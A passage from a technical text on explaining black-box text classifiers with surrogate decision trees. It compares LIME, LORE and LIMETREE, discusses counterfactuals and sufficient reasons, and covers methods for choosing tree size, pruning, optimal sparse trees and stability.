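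A surrogate may match the black box closely on fair samples but rely on different words. Li and colleagues tested for this with the book reviews. They took the ten words that most influenced the black box overall and checked how many of the ones that appeared in a given review were among the explanation's top words.

When the black box was a decision tree and the sample size was 10, LIME and a version of Tilia that combines ten runs both found 96.7% of the important words. LIME's R² was 53% and Tilia's was 99.9%, so the extra fidelity didn't help Tilia find more of those words. But Li and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two measures, and with a sample size of 400 the combined version of Tilia had the best scores for both black boxes. Their test is also limited because the words that matter most overall aren't necessarily the ones that decided how a particular review was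 classified.

A surrogate tree can have a high R² even if it tests none of the words the black box uses. Suppose the black box gives equal weight to 30 of a review's 60 words and ignores the other 30. Under LIME's deletions, and again leaving out the closeness weights, a full tree can reach an R² of about 0.88 by testing ten of the words that count, or about 0.77 by testing ten of the ignored words. The ignored words help because they tend to be deleted along with the others, so they indicate how much of the review is left. If LIME instead used a separate coin toss to keep or delete each word, the first tree's R² would be 0.33 and the second's would be 0.

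Tree-building software normally splits on words that affect the black box's output, but deep in a tree it can easily split on a word the black box ignores. Extra depth may then raise the fidelity score a little while adding such words to the explanation.

One black box in the eli5 tutorial is a real classifier that reads character sequences. When the tutorial explains it by deleting whole words, the surrogate has a divergence of 0.020, practically the same as in the tutorial's first example, where word deletion worked well. Its accuracy is 0.92 and the highlighted words look reasonable, but the black box doesn't use words at all. The tutorial then deletes characters instead and uses a surrogate based on character sequences, which is closer to how the black box works. With 5,000 altered versions of the text, this surrogate's accuracy is 0.56 and its divergence is 0.22. With 50,000 versions,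 they improve to 0.86 and 0.06, still worse than the word-based surrogate's scores. The two neighbourhoods are different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who chose the explanation with the best scores would have chosen the wrong one.

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, found a similar conflict among global explanations of random forests for tabular data. They compared 12 methods on 67 datasets and in 11 simulations where they knew which variables had an effect. In the classification simulations, the method that came closest to using the same variables as the forest was one that picks the forest's most typical tree, but other methods did better at prediction. A tree from a random forest can be very deep, so the surrogate that best preserves the black box's choice of variables may be too deep for people to read.

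## Can a tree too large to read still give short explanations?

Someone whose message landed in the spam folder usually wants one answer, such as which words to change. A program can find that answer by searching every leaf of a 500-leaf surrogate tree, so defenders of large trees argue that only the answer needs to be readable.

The best argument for this view is that limiting the tree's size can make the short explanation wrong. The depth-2 tree for the kidney-stone post was very inaccurate for the text missing only "kidney" and "pain", and a few more tests might have separated that text from the fragments that share its leaf. A small tree doesn't help people who never look at it, so for them the limit only adds errors.

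### A rule and its alternatives

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced a method called LORE that shows people statements from a local surrogate tree instead of the tree. It is for tables of data and for black boxes with two possible answers. It works as follows:

1. Generate cases close to the one being explained. A genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidates over several generations, spends half its effort on cases with the same label and half on cases with the other label.
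2. Fit a decision tree to these cases.
3. Turn the explained case's path into a rule.
4. Look at the paths that lead to the other label, and keep those with the fewest conditions that the explained case fails. These are the counterfactual rules.

In their example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000, and the black box refuses. The rule is that applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and want more than 5,000 are refused. Under one counterfactual rule, applicants over 25 who want 5,000 or less get the loan. Under another, clerks who own a car get it. These rules would be just as short if the tree had hundreds of other leaves.

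In State and colleagues' experiments, the trees for some people had no path to the other label. The balanced search in step 1 makes this less likely.

Guidotti and colleagues regard LORE's tree as interpretable too, because they expect the black box to behave simply near a single case, so LORE isn't an argument for enormous trees. But step 4 works on a tree of any size, and it is especially easy with word deletion, because the original text can fail only conditions that require a word to be absent. To find the smallest change that reverses the tree's label, a program checks every leaf with a different label and picks the one whose path requires the fewest words to be absent. It then reports those words.

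### Sentences instead of rules

The trees in XSPELLS test coordinates that mean nothing to a reader. Instead of showing the tree, XSPELLS shows example sentences, some with the same label as the original text and some with a different one.

Example sentences are easy to read, but the reader has to work out what they have in common. Suppose the black box labels the original sentence, "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", a complaint, and the counterexample is "The soup was hot and the waiter was friendly". Because both details changed, the reader can't tell whether the label depends on the temperature, the waiter or both. More examples may settle this, but then the explanation is no longer short.

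### How LIMETREE corrects its leaves

*LIMETREE*, by Sokol and Flach, makes the fullest case for drawing statements from trees. Its surrogate predicts the probabilities of several labels at once. The answers to "why a complaint rather than praise?" and "why a complaint rather than a question?" therefore come from the same tree and can't contradict each other, as they can when LIME fits a separate linear model to each label.

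The algorithm raises the depth limit one level at a time until the loss falls to a level that the user has chosen.

*LIMETREE* then offers an optional correction for errors like the one in the kidney-stone tree, which come from averaging over a whole leaf. The correction takes these steps for every leaf:

1. Find the text that reaches the leaf with the fewest deletions. This is the original text without the words that the path requires to be absent.
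2. Run the black box on that text.
3. Replace the leaf's value with the result.

In the kidney-stone tree, this would change the leaf for texts without "kidney" and "pain" from 0.66 to 0.894. A counterfactual read from that leaf would then be correct for the text a reader would assume it describes. The correction takes one query per leaf, so a tree with 500 leaves needs 500 queries, a tenth of LIME's default.

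The corrected value may be worse for other texts in the leaf. The black box returned only 0.376 when four more words were missing, so the original leaf value is off by 0.28 on that text and the corrected one would be off by 0.52. *LIMETREE* therefore limits its guarantee to statements drawn from the tree's structure, such as counterfactuals. It recommends querying the black box directly for what-if questions about other sets of deletions, if the black box is available and querying it doesn't take too many resources.

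The correction also can't guarantee that a counterfactual is the smallest one. If deleting "Tuesday" would change the black box's answer but the original text's path through the tree never tests for that word, the tree can't show this. It may report a valid three-word change when changing one word would have been enough.

### A million leaves for twenty words

A tree may need a separate leaf for every possible set of deletions to predict all of them correctly. For a text of 20 distinct words, that means 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 leaves and as many queries to fit them.

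Some black boxes, such as the one that responds to "not" and "good", need far fewer leaves. But if a classifier adds up word weights and no two sets of words have the same total, every combination of words gets its own probability, so an exact tree can't merge any leaves.

*LIMETREE* says that users can treat several words as a single feature, even if the words aren't next to each other. A message divided into eight phrases then needs a tree with at most 256 leaves, but the explanation can't separate the effects of words within a phrase. *LIMETREE* also notes that a tree with full fidelity yields more counterfactuals for each case, and that these may leak information about a black box its owner wants to keep private.

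### Fidelity and a pilot study

An earlier version of *LIMETREE* reports tests on 1,659 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The features were segments of each photograph, blacked out in every possible combination. A later version adds tests on tabular data, but neither version includes tests on text. The numbers below are weighted mean squared errors for the black box's three most probable labels, so lower is better.

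| Surrogate | Most likely label | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's linear model with all segments | 0.0367 | 0.0114 | 0.0063 |
| Tree of limited depth | 0.0320 | 0.0095 | 0.0062 |
| Tree of limited depth, corrected leaves | 0.0324 | 0.0099 | 0.0061 |
| Complete tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limited tree reduces the error only slightly. After taking square roots, the typical error for the most likely label falls from about 0.19 to 0.18. The complete tree has zero error because it has a leaf for every combination the experiment tested. Correcting the leaves slightly raised the error in two of the three columns, as expected from the kidney-stone example.

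The trees matched LIME once their depth reached 20–30% of the number of segments, or up to 50% with corrected leaves. *LIMETREE* describes this as relying on that share of the features, but a whole tree can use more features than any single path does. With ten segments, a tree of depth 3 tests at most three segments on each path but can test seven different segments in total.

These percentages would be much less reassuring for text, though nobody has shown that they apply there. For a photograph with ten segments, a depth equal to 20–30% of the number of features is 2 or 3, which allows at most eight leaves. For a text with 60 distinct words, it is 12 to 18, which allows up to 4,096 leaves at the low end and 262,144 at the high end.

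Sokol and Flach also ran a pilot study with eight people, most of whom had a background in machine learning. The participants saw pictures with three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, and had to say how the presence of one object affected the black box's confidence in another. They answered one set of questions using six LIME explanations and another using a single tree of depth 3 that covered six labels. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree, but all of them rated the tree difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy.

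Eight participants are too few to support firm conclusions. The study also didn't test the claim at issue, because participants had to extract the answers from the tree by hand. *LIMETREE* reasonably concludes that software should do this. Still, the group struggled even with a tree of at most eight leaves, which suggests that small trees aren't always easy to understand.

### Sixty words with gaps

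According to *LIMETREE*, a tree's size can harm only the diagram of the tree and the rules taken from its paths. A rule can be as long as the tree is deep, but *LIMETREE* claims that rules for text stay comprehensible at any length because software can display each one as the text with some words removed. If so, a text surrogate's size needs to be limited only when someone wants to see the tree itself.

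The following invented review has 60 words, all different, so it can serve as a test:

> We booked lunch on Tuesday for my sister's birthday. Service started slowly, but our waiter stayed friendly and apologised twice. The soup arrived cold, though everything after it tasted fresh. Dessert looked wonderful. Prices seemed fair until somebody added drinks nobody had ordered. They refused any refund at first, then offered vouchers instead. I would not return without calling ahead.

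Suppose that the black box labels it a complaint and that its path in a large surrogate tree has 20 tests. The answer to each is "present", so the path doesn't require the removal of any words. Displayed with as few deletions as possible, the rule is simply the whole review, which explains nothing. Software could instead keep only the 20 words on the path:

> … on Tuesday … slowly … friendly … apologised … soup … cold … fresh … wonderful … fair … added … nobody … refused … refund … then … vouchers instead … would not return …

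This is easier to take in than a list of 20 tests. *LIMETREE* is right that the display matters and that a rule about a text can't have more conditions than the text has distinct words.

But most readers would conclude that the black box reacted to the refused refund and the words "would not return", because those parts sound like a complaint. The display supports that conclusion no more than it supports the possibility that the black box reacted to "Tuesday". The words "friendly" and "wonderful" are there only because the tree tested for them, and they may well have counted against the label. *LIMETREE* itself mentions the criticism that rules don't make clear how each condition affects the prediction. Showing the rule as a text doesn't answer this criticism, and it may hide the problem by leading people to interpret the text instead of the rule.

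The display also loses part of the rule. A rule can require a word, forbid it or ignore it, but the display either shows the word or leaves it out. The 40 untested words can be present or absent in any combination without changing the tree's prediction, so the rule covers about a trillion versions of the review, of which the display shows one. For images, *LIMETREE* shades the irrelevant segments blue, and software could do the same with words.

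Counterfactuals work much better in this format. If deleting "not" and "refund" makes the classifier label the review positive, the software can show the complete review with those two words crossed out. Their effect is clear because nothing else has changed. The display works however many words the text or the tree contains, because only two words change.

### Cutting a path down to what matters

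A program can partly solve the problem of long rules by removing conditions that don't affect the prediction. The remaining conditions form a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that guarantees the tree's prediction whatever the other features are. Removing any of these values would break the guarantee. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) call this set a PI-explanation.

Consider a small tree that sorts newsgroup posts and tests for "stones" before "kidney":

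| "stones" | "kidney" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | medicine |
| absent | present | medicine |
| present | absent | Christianity |
| absent | absent | computer graphics |

The path for a post about kidney stones is "stones present and kidney present". But when "kidney" is present, both branches of the "stones" split give the same answer, so the path reduces to "kidney present".

In a large tree, a program can do the same thing mechanically:

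1. Start with all the conditions on the path.
2. Leave out one condition, and look for a leaf with a different label that a text could reach while meeting all the others.
3. If there is no such leaf, drop the condition for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat this for every condition.

The program can drop "stones" because both leaves with another label require "kidney" to be absent. If it dropped "kidney", a text could reach either of those leaves, so it keeps that condition. With 20 conditions and 500 leaves, the program makes at most about 10,000 such comparisons, which a computer can do easily but are far too many to do by hand.

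Superfluous conditions are so common that removing them is worthwhile for most trees. Izza and colleagues quote the statistician Leo Breiman: "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". They later traced this reputation to the expectation that trees are shallow and so have short paths. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, conclude instead that decision trees themselves need explaining. They add that running an explanation program is impractical where time or power is limited, so large trees can be defended this way only where such a program is available.

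A sufficient reason isn't always short. In the example of the 11 words of praise, there are 462 sufficient reasons, each six words long. The smallest counterfactuals each delete six words, and there are also 462 of them. These explanations are long because of the black box's rule, so neither a better program nor a better tree can shorten them.

A program that starts from the path can also miss the shortest explanation. Suppose that a message counts as spam if it contains "casino", or if it contains all of "free", "prize" and "claim". The tree tests for "free", "prize" and "claim" in that order, and tests for "casino" only if one of them is missing. For a message with all four words, the program reports the three words on the path, because removing any of them would leave too little to guarantee the spam label. But "casino" alone guarantees it, and the program can find that explanation only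 by considering words that the path doesn't test.

Even a perfect sufficient reason describes only the tree. Whether "kidney" also guarantees the label in the black box depends on the tree's fidelity. No single query can confirm that it does, because the claim covers every combination of the other words, but software can test the claim on a sample. If it runs the black box on 300 random versions of the text that keep "kidney" and the label never changes, probably no more than 1% of such versions would change it. If exactly 1% did, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be about 5%. This bound applies only to versions sampled in the same way.

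### The statement that the reader doesn't see

A short, true statement can mislead people about what it leaves out. *LIMETREE* explains a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, which the black box labels "tennis ball" with a probability of 99%. Blacking out the segment with the ball changes the label to "golden retriever" with 97%, which suggests that the black box predicts "tennis ball" only when the ball is visible. But blacking out another segment as well changes the label back to "tennis ball" with 94%, although the ball is still hidden.

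Both statements are correct about the black box. Someone who received only the explanation about the ball would form a false general picture, even though the explanation would pass a check against the black box. With a small tree, a reader could look at the neighbouring branches, but this photograph has eight segments, so its complete tree has 256 leaves.

Another difficulty is that somebody has to choose which statement to show. LORE's other illustration is a score for the risk of reoffending, where the rule for "high risk" refers to the person's age, race and previous offences. LORE reports two counterfactuals, one in which the person is over 40 and one in which they are of a different race. If a company reported only the first, its explanation would be true, short and checkable, but the person would have no reason to suspect that race affected the score.

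A defender can answer that the program should list every counterfactual of the smallest size. That works when there are two, as in this example, but not when there are 462. A program could also search a tree of any size for paths on which race changes the outcome, but only if someone thinks to ask. Reading a whole tree can reveal problems that nobody was looking for, which is much less likely when the tree is too large to read.

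### A different sample, a different path

Most local surrogates are fitted to randomly altered texts, so another random sample may produce a different tree. *LIMETREE* warns that fixing the random seed only makes the tree look stable. It suggests fitting the tree to every combination of alterations instead, which is practical for an image with a few segments but not for a text of 60 words.

The effect can be large when many words matter equally. In the 11-word example, the path of the full review has six words. If two runs pick them at random, they will share 3.3 words on average, and the chance that all six agree is 1 in 462. If a black box weights 60 words equally, two paths of ten tests will share fewer than two words on average. Two people with the same review could thus get almost entirely different explanations, even though each accurately describes a path in its own tree.

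Reducing the paths to sufficient reasons removes some of this variation. If another sample puts "kidney" at the top of the newsgroup tree, the path changes from two tests to one, but the reduced rule is "kidney present" either way. Two trees that always give the same prediction have the same sufficient reasons, whatever their shape, but a program may report a different one for each tree. In the spam example, a tree that tests for "casino" first gives the explanation "casino", while the equivalent tree described above gives "free, prize, claim".

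A small tree's first test is just as arbitrary when several words are equally good choices. But someone who can read the whole tree can see how the other words come in further down, which a single extracted path doesn't show.

### Which uses survive

The most important requirement is that someone can check a statement against the black box without reading the tree. If they can, the tree only has to suggest good candidate statements, and its size is just a computational problem.

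| Use | Check against the black box | With an unreadable tree |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of given deletions | One query | Works, but the tree is unnecessary |
| Finding a change that reverses the label | One query | Works |
| Finding the smallest such change | A query for every smaller change | Smallest for the tree, perhaps not for the black box |
| Finding words that secure the label | A few hundred random versions | Works, with a margin of error |
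| Showing examples with either label | One query per example | Works, but readers must find the pattern |
| Following one prediction by hand | None that confirms the path | Works only if the path is short |
| Understanding the whole neighbourhood | No practical check | Fails |
| Noticing a fault that nobody suspected | No practical check | Depends on which statement comes up |

Counterfactuals are therefore the strongest case for large trees. The sender of a blocked message can check the suggestion by deleting the words and sending it again, without trusting the tree or the company that fitted it. For a short text with 60 distinct words, software can find every single-word deletion that changes the result by trying all 60, without fitting a tree. Trees become more useful for larger changes, since the same text has 34,220 possible three-word deletions.

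The defence fails for people who want a surrogate to learn how a classifier behaves around a text. They would need to combine many short explanations, and having to combine 500 rules is what made the tree unreadable. Someone auditing a classifier for reliance on names or email headers can still search a large tree for them, but should not accept one well-chosen explanation as evidence that the rest of the tree is in order.

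## How should the size of a surrogate tree be chosen?

If people will read a surrogate tree, or follow a path through it, someone has to decide how much fidelity to give up for a smaller tree. Software can apply several rules for choosing the size, but each needs a number or a judgement that the software can't supply.

### Limits, requirements and penalties

Let *F*(*T*) be the fidelity of a tree *T*, here the share of held-out altered texts on which the tree and the black box give the same label, and let |*T*| be its number of leaves. One rule is to fix the largest size that readers can handle, *k*, and take the most faithful tree that fits:

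$$\max_T \; F(T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| \le k$$

The limit can apply to depth instead of leaves. If *k* suits the readers, they can use the tree, but it may match the black box poorly.

The opposite rule fixes a required fidelity, τ, and looks for the smallest tree that reaches it:

$$\min_T \; |T| \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(T) \ge \tau$$

*LIMETREE* searches this way when it adds levels to the tree until the loss is low enough. The resulting tree is as faithful as required, at least on the neighbourhood, but it can be any size. For the black box that counts 11 words of praise, requiring perfect fidelity produces a tree with 924 leaves.

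One can also add the loss and the size together:

$$\min_T \; \bigl(1 - F(T)\bigr) + \lambda\,|T|$$

This is LIME's objective with the number of leaves as the complexity term, and λ is the penalty for each leaf. The rule selects a tree with the lowest total among those considered, but that tree may still be too large to read or have unacceptably low fidelity.

The remaining option is to fit a tree of every size and plot fidelity against size. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the best combinations of the two as a Pareto frontier, which leaves out any tree that is both larger and less faithful than another. The curve shows how much fidelity each increase in size adds, but a person still has to choose the size.

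### An invented example

Suppose someone makes 5,000 altered versions of a review, fits trees to 4,000 of them and keeps the other 1,000 for testing. All the figures below are invented. The last two columns subtract a penalty for each leaf from the fidelity, so the best tree in each column is the one with the highest score.

| Depth | Leaves | Held-out fidelity | Gain per added leaf | Score, penalty 0.005 | Score, penalty 0.002 |
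|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.780 | | 0.770 | 0.776 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.860 | 0.0400 | 0.840 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.910 | 0.0167 | **0.875** | 0.896 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.930 | 0.0040 | 0.870 | **0.906** |
| 5 | 21 | 0.940 | 0.0011 | 0.835 | 0.898 |
| 6 | 38 | 0.945 | 0.0003 | 0.755 | 0.869 |
| 7 | 66 | 0.946 | 0.00004 | 0.616 | 0.814 |
| 8 | 110 | 0.944 | −0.00005 | 0.394 | 0.724 |

Limiting the depth to 3 gives a fidelity of 0.91. Requiring a fidelity of at least 0.93 results in a tree of depth 4. A penalty of 0.005 per leaf leads to depth 3, and lowering it to 0.002 leads to depth 4. Choosing by fidelity alone gives a tree of depth 7, with 66 leaves.

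That last choice has very little evidence behind it. The depth-7 tree agrees with the black box on 946 of the 1,000 test texts, and the depth-6 tree agrees on 945. The standard error of each score is about seven texts, so another test sample could easily reverse the order. Even the depth-5 tree, with less than a third as many leaves, agrees on only six fewer texts.

A deeper tree scores better only if the fidelity it gains per added leaf exceeds the penalty per leaf. Moving from depth 3 to depth 4 adds five leaves and 0.02 of fidelity, or 0.004 per leaf, so depth 4 scores better than depth 3 only if the penalty is below 0.004.

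A size limit can also select a tree that no penalty would. If the depth-3 tree had scored 0.88 instead of 0.91, it would still be the best tree with at most seven leaves, but no penalty would select it. Growing the tree from four leaves to seven would then raise the score less per added leaf than growing it from seven to twelve, so any penalty low enough to allow seven leaves would also allow twelve.

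### Cost-complexity pruning

The standard way to apply a penalty to trees is cost-complexity pruning, which Breiman and colleagues introduced in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. The algorithm first grows a large tree, then removes the branches that contribute least for their size. For the branch below a test *t*, it calculates

$$g(t) = \frac{R(t) - R(T_t)}{|T_t| - 1}$$

where *R*(*T<sub>t</sub>*) is the error that the branch makes as it stands, *R*(*t*) is the error if a single leaf replaces it, and |*T<sub>t</sub>*| is its number of leaves. Both errors are shares of all the texts used for fitting. The result is the reduction in error for each leaf that the branch adds.

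Suppose a branch with five leaves mislabels 40 of the 4,000 texts, and replacing it with a single leaf would raise that to 120. The four extra leaves prevent 80 errors, or 0.02 of the texts, so *g* is 0.02 / 4 = 0.005. Elsewhere in the tree, a test on "Tuesday" separates two texts labelled praise from two labelled complaint. It prevents two errors with one extra leaf, so *g* is 0.0005. A penalty of 0.002 removes the "Tuesday" test and keeps the larger branch.

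The algorithm cuts the branch with the lowest *g*, recalculates *g* for the remaining branches, and repeats until only one leaf remains. This produces a series of smaller and smaller trees, each the best choice for some range of penalties. A user can then compare these trees on held-out texts instead of guessing λ. Unlike a depth limit, pruning can remove a useless branch near the top and keep a useful one further down.

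But pruning finds the best tree only among those made by cutting branches off the large one. Suppose a greedy algorithm put "lunch" at the top of the tree when the black box responds only to "not" and "bad". Pruning can't replace that first test, so it must either keep "lunch" or reduce the whole tree to a single leaf.

Penalties also don't carry over from one loss to another. In scikit-learn, the penalty for classification trees, *ccp_alpha*, applies by default to an impurity measure instead of the share of wrong labels, so a value of 0.005 doesn't mean five wrong labels per thousand texts.

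### Who should set the limit?

Someone still has to choose *k*, τ or λ. Poyiadzi and colleagues write that complexity depends on the application and the user, and *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) leaves the choice of the best fidelity to the user and the domain. Both positions are reasonable, but neither provides specific values.

Setting the size limit and setting the required fidelity take different knowledge. How large a tree people can use depends on their task, time and training, and the best way to find out is to test a few trees with such readers. How much fidelity they need depends on what happens if the explanation is wrong, and the people who would be harmed by a wrong explanation should have a say in it.

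A developer looking for a bug can usually work with a large tree. Developers know how to read trees, can study one for ten minutes, and can check any suspicion by querying the black box. They can rule out a false lead with a few queries, whereas a small tree may leave out the branch that contains the fault. In the example, going from depth 4 to depth 5 adds nine leaves and corrects only ten test texts in a thousand, but if most of those ten contain the same irrelevant email header, they may be exactly what the developer needs to see. With a limit of 25 leaves and a required fidelity of 0.90, the developer could choose depth 3, 4 or 5, and might sensibly take the largest.

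Now suppose the black box has labelled a customer's letter to an insurer suspicious, and the customer wants to contest the decision. The customer will probably read one explanation once, with no training, so the size limit should be stricter. The fidelity requirement should be stricter too, because the customer may use their only appeal to challenge whatever the explanation mentions. If the limit is three tests and the required fidelity is 0.93, the depth-3 tree is not faithful enough. The depth-4 tree qualifies only if the path for the customer's letter has at most three tests, since the customer sees only that path.

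Average fidelity isn't enough for the customer either, because the average includes fragments that are missing most of the letter's words. The insurer should also check the tree on the full letter and on each version with one distinct word removed, which takes 61 queries for a letter with 60 distinct words.

The insurer is poorly placed to set these numbers alone, especially after seeing the trees. Suppose the depth-3 tree tests only for words about the accident, and the depth-4 tree also tests for the name of the customer's neighbourhood. The insurer could publish the smaller tree and defend it as easier to read. This would be harder if the insurer had to fix the limit and the required fidelity in advance, ideally with someone who represents customers.

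This is also a reason to prefer limits and requirements to penalties. A trial with readers can show whether they manage four questions in a row, but it's hard to think of one that would show whether an extra leaf is worth two or five texts in a thousand. In the example, that choice determines whether the tree has depth 3 or depth 4. Penalties are still useful for producing a range of candidate trees.

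### Searching for the best small tree

When a greedy tree of depth 3 reaches only 0.91, a better tree of the same depth may exist. Methods for optimal sparse trees look for it by comparing whole trees instead of choosing one test at a time. (A sparse tree is one with few leaves.)

In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) minimise the same sum as above, the share of wrong labels plus λ for each leaf. This is difficult because there are so many possible trees. For ten yes-or-no features, they count 1,000 trees of depth up to 2, about 5 million up to depth 3 and about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> up to depth 4. For 20 features, the count up to depth 4 is about 9 × 10<sup>28</sup>, and a text with 60 distinct words has far more possible trees.

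Their algorithm avoids most of this work by using branch and bound. It records the best total so far and discards any partial tree that can't beat it. Suppose the best total is 0.125 and the penalty is 0.005 per leaf. A partial tree has five leaves, and the ones that are already final mislabel 10% of the texts. Its total is at least 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125, so adding more tests can't bring it below the current best. The algorithm can discard this tree and every larger tree that keeps those final leaves.

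Hu and colleagues also prove some properties of any tree that minimises this sum. A test that leads directly to two leaves must correct at least a share λ of the texts, and every test must be reached by at least a share 2λ. With 4,000 texts and a penalty of 0.005, that means at least 20 corrections and at least 40 texts, which rules out tests like the one on "Tuesday". They also prove that the tree has at most 1/(2λ) leaves. A penalty of 0.005 therefore allows up to 100 leaves, so a penalty that seems strict does not guarantee a readable tree.

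*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were on average one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy trees, and as many as ten points more accurate on some datasets. Those trees predicted labels in ordinary data, but a gain of two points would raise the depth-3 tree in the example from 0.91 to 0.93, enough to meet both of the customer's requirements.

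But the search can be slow. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) timed STreeD, an exact method, on five tabular datasets with a limit of 600 seconds per run. They compared it with their own faster method, which repeatedly selects up to 20 promising features and searches for the best tree using only those.

| Maximum depth | Median time, exact search (seconds) | Median time, reduced search (seconds) |
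|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 98 | 13 |
| 4 | 607 | 18 |
| 5 | no tree | 42 |
| 6 | no tree | 95 |
| 7 | no tree | 224 |

At depths 2 to 4, the reduced search's training accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact method's in 60 of 75 comparisons. The reduced search doesn't prove that its tree is the best one, though, because the best tree may use a feature that the search never selected.

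These datasets had between 230 and 758 yes-or-no features and at least 10,000 records, so an exact search should be faster for 60 words and 4,000 altered texts. The time still matters to a business that has to explain many decisions, because 10,000 explanations at 98 seconds each would take one computer more than 11 days.

Babbar and colleagues save time differently with SPLIT, a method that optimises the first few levels on the assumption that a greedy algorithm will complete the tree, then replaces the greedy lower branches with optimal ones. They found that greedy choices do most harm near the top of a tree and little near the leaves. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an exact method, and a simpler version took about one second, with similar results on new data.

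Babbar and colleagues aim for trees with few leaves, which need not be shallow. They cite a 2018 analysis of users' ratings by Zhou, Liao and colleagues, in which deep trees seemed more interpretable than shallow trees with the same number of leaves. If that holds generally, limiting leaves is better than limiting depth for people who read the whole tree. It would be the wrong limit for someone who has to follow a long path.

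An optimal search can't help if every small tree is bad, as with the 11 words of praise, but it can show that this is the case. If it fails to reach the required fidelity at a given size, no tree of that size can reach it on the fitted texts. A greedy algorithm's failure doesn't show this, because the algorithm may have made a poor choice near the top of the tree. Most optimal methods measure error by counting wrong labels, so a surrogate for probabilities needs a version with a different loss.

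### Would another sample give the same tree?

Since random deletion can produce a different tree each time, stability is another reason to care about size. Larger trees have more tests that can change. Suppose each test has a 95% chance of being the same in a new sample, provided the tests above it are the same, and that separate branches vary independently. For the trees in the example, this gives the following chances:

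| Depth | Tests in the tree | Whole tree stays the same | One path of full length stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 74% | 86% |
| 4 | 11 | 57% | 81% |
| 5 | 20 | 36% | 77% |
| 7 | 65 | 4% | 70% |

Real trees probably get worse faster than this, because fewer texts reach the lower tests.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, built stability into the fitting. Before accepting a test, their algorithm estimates the chance that a fresh sample would lead to a different one. If that chance is too high, it generates more cases, asks the black box to label them and tries again. For two competing tests, the number of cases needed is roughly

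$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

where *n* is the current number, *p* is the estimated chance that the runner-up would win next time, and α is the chance one is willing to accept. *Z<sub>p</sub>* and *Z*<sub>α</sub> are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p* and α. If 4,000 texts leave a 30% chance that "pain" would replace "kidney" at the top, reducing it to 10% takes about 24,000 texts.

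In one application, the black box was a random forest that diagnosed depression from the answers to 88 questions, and the surrogate was a tree that used at most five of them for each patient. The tree's diagnosis matched the forest's about 90% of the time, and 86 of 100 repetitions produced the same tree. But some tests needed as many as 500,000 generated cases, although the original data covered only 836 patients. That many queries could be too slow or expensive for a large text classifier.

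A simulation in the same paper shows that a fidelity score alone can't reveal whether a surrogate tree is stable. The trees matched the forest about 95% of the time, and raising the maximum number of cases per test from 10,000 to a million barely changed that rate. But with a maximum of one million, all 100 repetitions gave the same tree, while lower limits gave several different ones.

A larger sample cannot break an exact tie, such as one between 60 equally weighted words, and near ties seem to be common. On Spambase, a set of emails described mainly by the frequencies of certain words and characters, Babbar and colleagues found at least 850 trees whose penalised score was within 0.01 of the best possible. Someone who publishes one such tree should say that the black box gives little reason to prefer it to the others.

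Zhou and colleagues also developed a rule for when to stop growing a tree. It tests whether the black box's predictions within a leaf vary more than chance would explain, and it works only for random forests and other models with a known sampling error. In their two case studies, the trees reached the maximum depth while the test was still detecting real differences. The rule can therefore prevent a surrogate from fitting noise, but the tree may still be too large for people to read.

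A simpler check is to refit the tree on fresh samples and count how often the important parts recur. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) reports that 81% of the trained trees shared the same first test on one medical dataset and 47% did on another. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) separates the stability of the chosen feature from that of its cut-off. Tests for the presence of a word have no cut-off to vary, so only the choice of word matters.

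How to measure a tree's size depends on what the reader will see. The insurance customer sees the words on the letter's path through the tree, while the developer sees all the distinct words in the tree. Comparisons between methods should use trees of equal size, since otherwise a method may look more stable only because it builds smaller trees. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) does this by pairing trees with the same number of leaves.

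If the lower tests vary most, it helps to generate new texts for each branch instead of dividing the same 4,000 into smaller and smaller groups. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* reports that this kind of sampling greatly reduced overfitting in larger trees. It is easy to do with word deletion, because the program can keep or remove the words that the path specifies and vary the rest.

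### A procedure

The following steps assume that a person will read the tree or one of its paths.

1. Before fitting anything, write down who will read the explanation and what they will do with it. Set a size limit that such readers can manage, on leaves if they will read the whole tree and on path length if they will see only one path.
2. Set the required fidelity according to the cost of a wrong explanation, and choose how to measure it. Then set a required stability, for example that the words on the path recur in 16 of 20 refits.
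3. Generate the neighbourhood and divide it into texts for fitting and texts for testing. Fit trees of increasing size, or use cost-complexity pruning, and plot their held-out fidelity.
4. Keep the trees that meet both the size limit and the fidelity requirement. Normally take the smallest. Take a larger one only if the reader's task benefits from the extra detail, as the developer's does.
5. If no tree qualifies, run an optimal search at the size limit.
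6. Compare the chosen tree with the black box on the original text and on every version that lacks one word.
7. Refit the tree on fresh samples and count how often the relevant parts recur. If they vary too much, draw more texts or try a smaller tree that still meets the fidelity requirement.
8. Measure the final tree's fidelity on altered texts that played no part in the choice. The best of eight scores is likely to be slightly too high, because luck helps to decide which tree comes out on top.

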